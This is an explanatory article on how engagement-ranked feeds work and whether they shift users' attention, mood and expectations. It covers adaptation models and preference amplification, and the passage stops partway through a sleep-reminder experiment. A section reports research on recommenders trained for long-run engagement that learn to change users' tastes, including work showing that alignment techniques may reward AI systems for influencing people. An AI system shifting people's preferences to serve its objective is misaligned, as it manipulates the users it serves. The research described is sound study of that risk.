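# Recommender systems and gradual shifts in users' attention, emotion and expectations

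## What a personalised feed does and what a baseline shift means

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and chooses or orders items accordingly. Recommender systems fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, the main feeds of Instagram, Facebook and X, and TikTok's For You page. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), citing the data company Statista, reports that American adults average 46 minutes a day on YouTube and 48 on TikTok. The TikTok figure comes to nearly 300 hours a year.

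After a person has watched a personalised video feed at that rate for a year, a novel they once enjoyed may not hold their attention as long as it did. A slow conversation with a friend, or an evening with nothing planned, may feel flatter than it used to. The feed may have caused these changes, or they might have happened anyway because of something else that year, such as a new job or a bad winter.

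### From candidates to a feed

Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter all switched to ranking by engagement from chronological order or some other scheme. Twitter, now X, has since published much of its ranking code, so its process is easy to follow step by step.

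Each time a user opens X's For You feed, the system gathers candidate posts, mainly from the recent posts of accounts the user follows and from a similarity search through everyone else's posts, according to the documentation that accompanies the code (X, 2026). Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A few thousand posts enter this process on each fresh request, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walkthrough of the August 2026 code. *Baseline and Incremental*, by the Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that the late stage of ranking on Instagram scores a few hundred posts.

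For every candidate, a model then predicts about sixty quantities, including how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The predictions rest mostly on the past behaviour of the user and of people who have behaved similarly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with clips averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves data on more than half a million videos. Even so, individual predictions are poor. Narayanan notes that users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts on most platforms, and about one in twenty on TikTok.

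The system combines the predictions into one number per post:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The company chooses the weights. The Russian-language report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists those in X's August release: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take that action. The probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so its weight has to be large to matter at all. Some readers of the code overlooked this and wrongly concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X also keeps changing the weights. By December 2026, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like counted 0.708 and "not interested"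 −55.72.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much depends on the weights. A user follows two accounts. One has posted a photo of a garden, the other an argument about a parking ban. The sum uses only three of the August weights.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: contribution | Argument: probability | Argument: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
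| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.078 | | 0.097 |

The user is three times as likely to like the photo, but the argument still ranks first because a reply carries ten times the weight of a like. The photo could rank first without any change in the user's tastes. This would happen if the reply weight were below about 3.8, or if the gardener followed the user back. JOPR found that X's code makes an exception for original posts between people who follow each other, raising the reply weight from 5 to 20, which would give the photo a score of 0.138.

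After the sum, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and multiplies those of posts from strangers by 0.75. It then selects the top 50 posts so that it can still show 35 after some fail a later visibility check. X records what the user does with those 35 and uses that record to make its next predictions. This kind of learning can undo a well-meant change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that altered the ranking of about 0.25 percent of daily recommended videos to improve users' well-being. The recommender appeared to learn from the alteration and reverse its intended effect.

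Nearly everything in the sum concerns what the user will do within moments of seeing a post. Narayanan explains that this is because a platform may care about keeping people happy for years but has no good way to connect a decision about one post to an outcome that distant, whereas it can detect a tap immediately. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that platforms that do try to optimise for the long term mostly measure retention and sustained engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) named well-being over months to years as a major open problem for the field, and the 2026 paper still calls it open.

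A ranking formula can affect users' mood even if it has no term for mood. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that a designer who chooses a recommendation algorithm also implicitly chooses an influence on users' behaviour, mood and preferences. But nobody can tell the size or direction of that influence from the code. Narayanan made this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* when Twitter first published its formula, explaining that the effects run through a feedback loop between users and algorithm that takes research and experiments to understand. High predicted engagement is also not good evidence that a user wants a post. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's ranking treated outrage as interest.

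### What a baseline is

A baseline is a person's usual level of attention, mood or stimulation, against which they judge new experiences. For attention, it is how long they ordinarily stay with a given kind of task, such as a chapter or a lecture, and how much effort that takes. For affect, meaning felt emotion and mood, it is the level around which their feelings vary over several weeks. Expectations are harder to define, but they include how soon a video should get to the point, how much novelty an ordinary evening should contain and how hostile strangers usually are. These baselines can shift separately, so someone may start to find novels slow but remain as cheerful as before.

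Engineers use "baseline" in a different sense. For Chen and colleagues, a viewer's baseline is their past rate of some action, such as liking posts. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). This kind of baseline tracks only actions. A person could keep liking posts at a steady rate through a year in which their mood sinks, so a platform's logs can't replace a measure of mood.

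A baseline shift is a change in a person's usual level of attention, emotion or expectations that lasts for a stated time after the exposure that caused it has ended. Much of what people notice in themselves after scrolling is instead a momentary reaction or a habit. A viewer who gets angry at a clip of a street fight, but is no longer angry by dinner, has had a momentary reaction. A habit is an action that a familiar cue sets off, such as taking out the phone whenever a lift door closes, without having decided to. It can persist for years without changing how dinner, books and friends feel. Momentary reactions might add up to a baseline shift through adaptation, in which the response to a lasting stimulus fades as the person's reference point moves toward it, but the reactions alone do not prove that this has happened.

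Habit and a baseline shift can produce the same behaviour. Two people might each put down a novel after four pages and reach for the phone, one out of habit because it is there, and the other because the novel has come to seem slow. If both left their phones in another building for a few evenings, the first should read on and the second should still be bored. This test would help to tell habit from a baseline shift, but not in every case, since some people also find a missing phone distracting.

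### Three tests for a claimed shift

Anyone who claims that a feed has shifted people's baselines has to show that the response to the same stimulus has changed, that the change lasts after exposure ends, and that curation (the selection and ordering of what the user sees) caused it.

The stimulus has to stay the same, because otherwise a change in response may come from the stimulus rather than the person. A user who reports more boredom in December than in January may have been reading duller books. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people the same passage, film clip or silent wait both times. The feed itself is a poor test because its contents change along with the user. Someone who skips videos faster after a year might have a shorter attention span, but they might equally be getting worse videos or have become quicker at spotting the ones they dislike.

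Any claim that a change persists needs a stated duration. A person tested ten minutes after scrolling may still be agitated, and a change that disappears over a weekend is a different finding from one that lasts three months. Lasting effects of a feed are at least possible. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, and the effects persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. This result may not extend to mood or attention, however. A person can keep an opinion because they remember the argument for it, and it is not obvious what would similarly sustain a change in attention span.

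Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. People change over a year whatever they watch, so comparing a person before and after is not enough. The comparison should be with the same person in the same year without that curation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* takes this approach, judging changes in preference against how preferences would have changed with no recommender. What replaces the feed also matters. Giving up the phone removes the messages, the camera and the late nights along with the algorithm, so a happier user afterwards is weak evidence about ranking. Swapping a ranked feed for a roughly chronological one in the same app isolates ranking better, but it also changes time spent. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* records that in experiments of this kind in 2020, time spent fell by an average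 of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. If mood had improved in such a trial, the reason might have been different posts or just fewer of them.

### Random assignment and effect sizes

Researchers cannot observe the same person using two different feeds over the same period, so they compare groups. A computer randomly assigns people to a feed, and with enough people the groups are alike on average in age, temperament, loneliness and every other trait, including those no one thought to measure. Comparing heavy users with light users is less reliable because the two groups may have differed from the start. Loneliness, for instance, might lead people to scroll more. In the randomised experiment, the control group keeps the ordinary feed and lives through the same winter and elections as the treated group, so the difference between the two groups' changes leaves out the effects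 of events that both experienced.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run around the 2024 American presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. Of these, 2,729 were randomly assigned to the platforms' default ranking and the rest to one of five alternatives, most of them meant to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties. Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of that hostility by 0.027 standard deviations over six months.

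A standard deviation (SD) measures how much scores typically vary between people. If people rate their mood from 0 to 10 with an average of 6 and an SD of 2, roughly two thirds of them fall between 4 and 8, and an effect of 0.5 SD is one point on the scale. Expressing effects in SDs lets researchers compare results from different questionnaires. An effect of 0.5 SD would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 69% of that group, while an effect of 0.027 SD would move them above about 51%. One part of the index is the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other party on 100-point scales, where the change was about 1.5 points.

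Detecting small effects requires large trials. With 100 people in each group, the averages will typically differ by about 0.1 SD by chance, even if the feeds do nothing. With 10,000 in each, the typical chance difference is about 0.01 SD. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, which makes a large average effect of their changes unlikely but leaves a very small one possible. The average can also be near zero because some people got better and others got worse. Since the control group used the ordinary engagement-ranked feeds, the result concerns the difference between those feeds and five modified versions of them. It doesn't show how the ordinary feeds affect well-being compared with no ranking at all.

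The trial provides strong evidence that the extension reduced hostility. It could not show whether the drop would have outlasted a return to the default feed, because the final survey went out in the week before 20 January 2025, while the extension was still changing what people saw.

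## How repeated exposure can move a person's reference point

A feed can change someone for months only if what they watched changes how they react to everything else. Psychologists have proposed several processes that could do this, most of them before the web existed. Under one, repetition makes content dull, while under another it makes the same content more likeable.

### Adaptation level

In the late 1940s the American psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against an average of similar stimuli they have met before, which he called the adaptation level. A parcel feels heavy to someone who usually lifts letters and light to someone who usually lifts furniture. A stimulus at the adaptation level feels neutral. Each new experience counts toward the average, so anything that stays constant for long enough comes to feel neutral too. Helson worked mainly on perception,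 but *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) notes that he argued the theory also covered other kinds of experience. Applied to a feed, the theory predicts that the feed will give less pleasure as users get used to it, and that quieter activities will start to feel worse than normal.

*Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) reviews later research on Helson's theory. Sarris found in 1967 that extreme weights affected people's judgements less than Helson's formula predicted. In 1968, Parducci showed that people also judge a stimulus by where it falls between the best and worst they have experienced, and by how it ranks among the others. If the same is true of feeds, one spectacular clip would make every ordinary clip seem worse, even if the average hardly changed.

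Stevens objected in 1958 that some of Helson's evidence showed only a change in the labels people used. A person who calls the same weight "heavy" among light ones and "light" among heavy ones may feel the same thing both times. Similarly, someone who calls a novel slow after a year of short videos might have changed only what they mean by "slow".

### A worked example

Helson's average also ignored time, so that a dinner last year counted as much as one last week. Frederick and Loewenstein set out a widely used formula that gives recent experience more weight. A simple version is:

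baseline tomorrow = b + a(x − b)

felt value = x − b

Here b is today's baseline, x is today's level of stimulation, and a is the share of the gap between them that closes each day. If a is 0, the baseline never moves, and if a is 1, it equals today's level of stimulation by tomorrow.

Suppose a person's days have been at level 5 for years, so their baseline is also 5. A new feed raises the level to 7, and a is 0.05. On the first day the feed feels 2 points better than normal. The baseline then moves to 5.1, and each day after that it closes 5% of the remaining gap. After 30 days the person leaves the feed and goes back to level 5.

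| Time | Baseline | How the feed (level 7) feels | How an activity at level 5 feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 days on the feed | 5.60 | +1.40 | −0.60 |
| 14 days on the feed | 6.02 | +0.98 | −1.02 |
| 30 days on the feed | 6.57 | +0.43 | −1.57 |
| 14 days after leaving | 5.77 | +1.23 | −0.77 |
| 30 days after leaving | 5.34 | +1.66 | −0.34 |

After a person has used the feed for a month, it has lost most of its pleasure, and an evening that used to feel normal feels about 1.6 points below normal. Once the person stops using it, half of the shift disappears in about 13.5 days.

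These numbers are all illustrative. None were measured in feed users, and there is no agreed scale of stimulation on which a feed would score 7. The felt values are also only relative to the person's reference point. Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant for experiences that are good or bad in themselves, because an average pizza is still pleasant. An activity at −1.57 might therefore still be enjoyable, though less than before.

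The model is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter. One is that the baseline falls as easily as it rises, so no single value of a can produce a large shift that builds up in a month and lasts for a year. If a were 0.5, the shift would build up and vanish within days. If a were 0.005, half of it would remain after about 138 days, but a month on the feed would have moved the baseline by less than 0.3 points.

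The choice of x matters even more. Setting it to 7 assumes that the feed determines the level for the whole day, but American adults average only 48 minutes a day on TikTok, or 5% of a sixteen-hour waking day. If the baseline followed the average over all waking hours, x would be 5.1, and the baseline could never rise above that.

People may also keep several reference points. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that a Christmas bonus probably doesn't make January's salary disappointing, because people don't see the two as comparable. If so, a feed could raise someone's standard for videos without affecting how they find novels. But Frederick and Loewenstein also think that a single memorable experience can spoil ordinary ones for years, in which case 48 minutes could have an influence far out of proportion to the 5% of the day they take up. Much of the popular worry about feeds depends on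 which of these ideas is closer to the truth.

### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied adaptation level to happiness in general. They argued that people get used to each improvement in their lives and return to neutral, so lasting happiness would require an endless supply of new improvements. They called this the hedonic treadmill. To provide such a supply, a feed would have to keep finding better videos, and its level would have to rise very quickly. In the worked example, it would have to rise by 0.1 every day, from 7 to 10 in the first month, to keep feeling 2 points better than normal.

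In hedonic treadmill theory, "baseline" can mean either the standard by which someone judges experiences, which shifts, or their usual mood, which stays the same. A strict version of the theory therefore predicts that a feed can make books seem dull for a time but can't make anyone permanently less happy.

The best-known evidence for the hedonic treadmill came from a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, which compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 controls. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) re-examines the study's figures and reports that the accident victims were about 0.75 SD less happy than the controls, although psychologists often cited the study as showing that people adapt to almost anything. That difference would put a typical accident victim below about 77% of the control group.

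Diener and colleagues kept the idea of adaptation but revised the theory in five ways. Most people's usual mood is above neutral, and it differs from person to person. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and satisfaction with life can move separately. The usual level can change, and people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. In a German survey that followed people for 17 years, 24% reported a significantly different level of well-being in the last five years than in the first five, and for 9% the level had changed by about two standard deviations or more. Widows and widowers took about eight years to return most of the way to their earlier level. People who became disabled showed very little adaptation.

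People's usual level of happiness can change for years, but the clearest examples followed events such as losing a spouse or a job. It is hard to know what they imply for something as minor as a feed, even one that people use every day. The fact that different feelings can change separately is more relevant. A feed could make someone enjoy things less without making them more anxious or sad, and a study that measured only distress would miss this.

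### Habituation and sensitisation

Habituation is a simpler process, which researchers have studied mostly through immediate reactions rather than happiness. Rankin and colleagues, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, define it as a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus that does not come from tired senses or muscles. Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of its features, which says that the response recovers, at least partly, when the stimulus stops. But *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* cites an updated list on which some effects last for hours, days or weeks. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* also includes much slower recovery after a very large number of exposures. In the worked example, by contrast, half of the shift disappears in 13.5 days whether the person has used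 the feed for a month or for five years.

Researchers who pooled studies of short videos and attention have suggested habituation as an explanation, but it's unclear how well this fits a feed. A novel stimulus can restore a habituated response, and almost every clip is new. Luhmann and Intelisano also describe a model in which variety slows adaptation to good experiences. But habituation can spread between stimuli that share features, so viewers might stop reacting to loud openings and fast cuts while still reacting to what the videos are about.

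Rewards can also lose their effect through habituation. In an experiment reported in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, animals could turn on a light for five seconds by poking their snouts into a hole. They did this most in the first six minutes of each half-hour session and less later on. When every poke turned on the light, this pattern appeared in all the test sessions, so the animals must have regained at least some interest between sessions. A person who gets bored after half an hour of scrolling and is keen again the next morning may be showing the same habituation and recovery, which is not a baseline shift.

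Sensitisation, the reverse of habituation, is a growing response to a repeated stimulus. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a disliked roommate who becomes more irritating over time. They also describe Weinstein's interviews with people living near a new highway. Between four and sixteen months after it opened, their irritation stayed the same, but the share who thought they would never get used to the noise rose from 30% to 52%.

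Habituation and sensitisation predict opposite responses to upsetting posts. After four months of angry arguments in a feed, habituation would leave a user less bothered by each new one, while sensitisation would leave them more bothered. Which occurs may depend on intensity, since habituation happens more readily with weak stimuli and researchers have seen sensitisation to some painful and intense ones. Some users in a trial could also habituate while others become sensitised, producing an average change of zero.

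Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguish a shifted reference point from desensitisation, a distinction that would help in designing a test. A person whose reference point has moved still notices small differences between experiences, while a desensitised person reacts less to everything, good or bad. If a year on a feed had raised a user's reference point, they should enjoy a gentle film less than before and find a mildly unpleasant one worse. If it had desensitised them, both films should affect them less.

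### Familiarity and surprise

In the mere exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968, people come to like neutral things more just by encountering them repeatedly. This is the opposite of what adaptation predicts. In one experiment, people saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and each extra showing of a shape raised its rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale.

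The increase eventually reverses. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) studied 125,000 users of a music streaming service who had each encountered at least one newly released track 40 times. The chance that a user listened for at least 30 seconds peaked at about the twelfth exposure and then fell. On the fitted curve, which matches the data only roughly, the chance rises by less than one percentage point from the second exposure to the twelfth, then falls by about five points by the fortieth. These users were mostly fans, since few others would play a track that often. The chance did not rise for classic rock albums, which most listeners already knew.

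Feeds seldom show the same clip 40 times, but they do repeat creators, jokes and formats. Through the mere exposure effect, this repetition would make a new format more appealing for a while before it became stale. The effect gives no reason to expect people to enjoy novels less.

Reinforcement concerns what people do more than what they enjoy. B. F. Skinner showed that animals repeat actions that bring rewards. In later versions of the idea, a reward reinforces an action when it is better than expected. A feed of uniformly good videos would become less reinforcing as the user came to expect them, while a mostly mediocre feed with an occasional excellent video would keep producing pleasant surprises. Most feeds look more like the second kind, since users engage with few of the posts recommended to them. Reinforcement and adaptation together could explain why someone checks a feed more and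 more often while enjoying it less.

### Building these effects into models of users

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three of these effects into equations for simulated users. They represent a user's taste and each item as lists of numbers, and the user gives a high rating when the two lists match well. After each recommendation the taste changes according to one of these rules, where γ sets the speed:

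- Mere exposure: change in taste = γ(item − taste)
- Operant conditioning (reinforcement): change in taste = γ × size of surprise × (item − taste) after a good surprise, or (−item − taste) after a bad one
- Hedonic adaptation: change in taste = γ(fixed baseline − taste)

The surprise depends on how the current rating compares with an average of past ratings, in which recent ones count more.

The mere exposure rule moves a person's taste toward what they see, so they enjoy the content more. The worked example has the same form, but it moves their standard of comparison, so they enjoy the content less. The rule for hedonic adaptation, unlike the worked example, has a fixed baseline, so on its own it rules out any lasting shift by assumption.

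In the simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew a user's taste toward whatever it kept recommending if that taste followed the mere-exposure rule. Under the surprise rule, the user went through cycles of liking a topic more and more until their expectations caught up, losing interest almost completely, and eventually starting again with another topic. Curmei and colleagues knew of no such cycles in the psychological literature and thought they might indicate a weakness in the model.

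The study also tested a recommender that deliberately pushed users further in the direction their taste was already moving. With mere-exposure users, who come to like what they see repeatedly, it achieved both higher engagement and more variety than a standard method. So a platform that does well on both measures may still be changing what its users like.

Curmei and colleagues did not test any of this on platform data, and the psychological evidence behind their adaptation rule covers only short periods. People's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and their happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points over three days. The paper also cites the 1978 lottery study as finding that major events had a negligible effect on happiness, although Diener and colleagues had shown otherwise 16 years before the paper appeared.

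Other researchers have since built on these equations. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) object in *Ex2Vec* that if each new item shifts a user's whole taste, the user must like their old favourites less, although a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. In their model, repeating a song brings the user closer only to that song, and the effect fades with time. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, use hedonic adaptation to model people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. This behaviour limits the drift, but partly because the model assumes that users are pulled back toward their original opinions.

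The speeds in such models are mostly guesses. The simulator in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) moves every user's taste a fifth of the way toward each item they respond to well, a rate set by hand. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025), which uses the three effects to schedule advertisements, gives 0.98 as the real-world value of a parameter for how slowly the effect of past ads fades. It credits this value to Curmei and colleagues, whose study was a simulation and estimated nothing from platform data.

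### The "dopamine baseline"

A popular version of the worry is that feeds deliver so many bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and motivation, that they reset the brain's "dopamine baseline" and ordinary pleasures stop feeling rewarding. "Dopamine baseline" could mean the amount of dopamine present between bursts, the number of receptors available to respond to it, or the brain's capacity to make more, and one may change without the others changing.

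Human studies can test parts of this claim, but only indirectly. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, so it does not measure dopamine even when it shows activity in a reward-related area while someone watches videos. PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer, can estimate receptor availability or detect dopamine release during a task. Finding such release during scrolling would show that videos affect the dopamine system while people watch them, as many enjoyable things probably do, but not that videos reset it. A difference between heavy and light users would not show a reset either, because it might have been there from the start.

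Good evidence for a reset would require randomly assigning people to feeds, scanning their brains before and after months of use, and scanning them again after a break. The change in the scans would also have to accompany a weaker response to ordinary pleasures.

People who make the claim often compare feeds with drugs. Frederick and Loewenstein write that continual heavy use of cocaine or amphetamine may weaken the brain's reward pathways. But these drugs act chemically on the dopamine system, while a video reaches it through sight and hearing, so the drug evidence doesn't show whether a video has any such effect or how large it would be. Dopamine also plays no part in the worked example, where a novel still comes to seem dull. A user who finds books boring after a year of scrolling may well have a changed reference point, but their boredom isn't evidence for the dopamine explanation.

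### Why a shift might last

Adaptation usually reverses, which is a good reason to doubt lasting harm. Habituated responses tend to recover, and in the worked example most of the shift is gone a month after the person leaves. In the opponent-process theory of Solomon and Corbit (1974), a pleasant stimulus triggers an opposite reaction that is strongest just after the stimulus ends and then fades, while the baseline stays fixed. On this account, someone who feels flat after deleting an app is having an after-effect that will fade with time.

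The shift would last only if something slowed or blocked this recovery. People may adapt more slowly to losses than to gains, as Strahilevitz and Loewenstein proposed in 1998, and leaving an exciting feed would be a loss. If the daily adaptation rate a were 0.05 on the way up but 0.01 on the way down, half of the shift would remain after about 69 days instead of 13.5.

A past high point could also remain a separate standard against which people judge later experiences. Frederick and Loewenstein cite Parducci's account of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution and, judging by their memoirs, felt poor for the rest of their lives. They kept comparing what they had with what they used to have. It is unclear whether anyone remembers a video feed in this way.

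Someone who replaces TikTok with another short-video app hasn't gone back to level 5, so we shouldn't expect their reference point to fall. In other cases the reference point might recover without the person feeling any better. Someone who stays away from feeds altogether may find that three years of scrolling have left them a slower reader with fewer friends to call. An evening that used to be at level 5 might now be at level 4, and would feel a point worse than it once did even after their reference point had returned to 5.

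## How users and recommender systems change each other

In the worked example of adaptation, the feed stayed at level 7 while the person got used to it. A real feed changes as the system learns from what the person does. If someone tires of one kind of video and starts skipping it, the system will soon show them another kind. Because the user and the feed change together, it is hard to tell how much of any change is in the user.

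### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user watches a clip about restoring old furniture to the end. The platform records the watch time and uses it as training data. At the next update, the system raises its estimate of this user's interest in furniture. When the user next opens the app, furniture clips score higher, and a few replace other clips in the feed. The user watches some and skips others, which gives the system its next batch of data.

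The system gets this feedback only on what it shows. If a user would love chess videos but is never shown one, the system gets no evidence of that interest and can go on underestimating it for years.

Suppose that after three months on a platform, a user is watching an hour of furniture clips a week. Seeing so many of them may have made the user more interested in furniture, or the user may have been willing to watch that much from the start and the system took three months to detect it. The platform's logs could look identical in both cases, even though the user changed only in the first.

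### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a study from Harvard and Facebook, worked out what would happen if recommendations did change people's interests a little each time. Like Curmei and colleagues, they describe each user and each item with a list of numbers, one for each feature. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives a score, which the system turns into a prediction:

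predicted chance of a like = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance. The system picks items at random but favours those with high scores. The user's real chance of liking an item differs from the prediction by an amount called drift. For a positive score:

real chance = predicted chance + γ × (1 − predicted chance) × 2.33 × score × e^(−score²)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how easily the user is influenced. Drift raises the chance of a like when the score is positive and lowers it when the score is negative. It is strongest for fairly mild interests and is weaker for strong ones, on the assumption that people with firm opinions seldom change them much.

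Suppose a single topic has a score of 0.5 and γ is 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the real chance is 79%. The system corrects its estimate, which raises the score to 0.67 on average (with the learning rate from the study's main simulations). It now predicts 66%, but the real chance has risen to 83%. Because the real chance stays above the prediction, each correction leads to another.

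Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the overall strength of the user's estimated interests increases at every step if the user starts with at least a slight interest or dislike and the items differ in enough ways to cover every feature in the model (formally, the matrix of item features must have full rank). The estimates could stop changing only if the user were completely indifferent to everything. If the features are also uncorrelated, every individual score moves further from zero, so the user's likes and dislikes both grow stronger.

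Interests drift without limit in this sense, but the theorem doesn't give the speed of the drift. If the learning rate stays constant, the strength of interest has no ceiling, because the process has no other point where it could stop. The process can still slow almost to a halt. In the one-topic example, a step adds 0.17 to the score when the score is 0.5, about 0.005 when it is 2, and 0.00002 when it is 3. At a score of 3, the predicted chance of a like is already 95%.

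A bigger problem is that the model defines the user's tastes as the system's estimate plus drift. If the system wrongly gave a high score to a topic the user hated, the model's user would come to like it. If γ were 0, the system's prediction would be right from the first day and nothing would change. So the theorem shows what would follow if people drifted in this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

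In the study's simulations, a user with an initial interest in problematic items received more and more of them, even when they made up as little as 0.1% of the catalogue. The study also includes a test on Facebook's real video recommender, among people for whom videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, averaged more than a quarter of what they were shown over a week. For 37,000 of them, Facebook cut the ranking scores of these videos to a tenth, and it left the ranking unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the ordinary ranking had been showing them more borderline videos than was good even for engagement. The test doesn't show whether the earlier videos had increased their appetite for more.

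### When changing the user pays

In this model, the system changes people only as a by-product of predicting their next response. But a system trained to maximise engagement over months could score better by changing them.

Suppose a user clicks on 10% of woodworking videos and 6% of football videos, but would become a football fan after 100 football videos and click on 15% of them from then on. Over the next 100 videos, showing only woodworking would get 10 clicks and showing only football would get 6. Over the next 1,000, woodworking would get 100 clicks and football 141 (6 from the first 100 videos and 135 from the other 900). A system trained to maximize clicks over the 1,000 videos could learn to show football, although nobody had asked it to create football fans, and the same would be true if the second topic were street fights.

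Albanie and colleagues, among others, had written about this incentive by 2017. Micah Carroll and colleagues then proposed a way to measure and limit its effects, briefly in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) and at length in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and how these change, so engineers can simulate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it.

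To decide which changes to worry about, Carroll and colleagues used two reference points: the preferences a user had at the start, and those the user would have developed with a randomly chosen feed, which stands in for having no recommender. Training rewards the recommender for engagement, as usual, but also for choosing items that would have suited the user under both sets of preferences.

The test used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The table shows how valuable the users' choices were when judged by each set of preferences.

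| Recommender | By the preferences users ended up with | By their initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training produced 31% more engagement than short-run training, but the content had about zero value by users' original standards. The penalty prevented most of this but lost about 30% of the engagement, which few companies would give up willingly. Short-run training also shifted users in the same direction, though less, so it is not a complete solution.

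Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the incentive would appear, and they say that it will not appear in all real settings. Their reference points are also debatable. If someone discovers opera through a feed and comes to love it, their preferences have moved away from both reference points, and the method would penalise the recommender. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

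*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a later theoretical paper, extends the problem to AI systems in general. Its mathematical framework allows a person's standards to change, so the same outcome may be good by their old standards and bad by their new ones. The paper shows that in such cases, existing techniques for aligning AI with human preferences may reward AI systems for influencing people in questionable ways.

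The evidence from live platforms so far covers how recommender systems are trained, not how that training affects people's tastes. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work at Spotify on listening that develops over months. One model there predicts "stickiness", or how strong a habit a user will form of listening to a particular item. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes similar work at Pinterest, using training rewards for deeper sessions and for users taking up activities beyond their established interests. These rewards improved engagement and retention in randomised tests, and several parts of Pinterest now use them.

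A reward for new interests might help people find things they would always have liked, or it might create new tastes. Retention could rise in either case. The kind of training that worried Carroll and colleagues is now in use, but better retention doesn't show that it has the effect they found in simulation.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

The clearest evidence of a feedback loop on a live platform comes from the field experiment mentioned earlier, which Luo, Yao and Zhang describe in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a bedtime campaign in spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record clips of less than half a minute telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep.

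The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the scores of these clips for those users. The bonus ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

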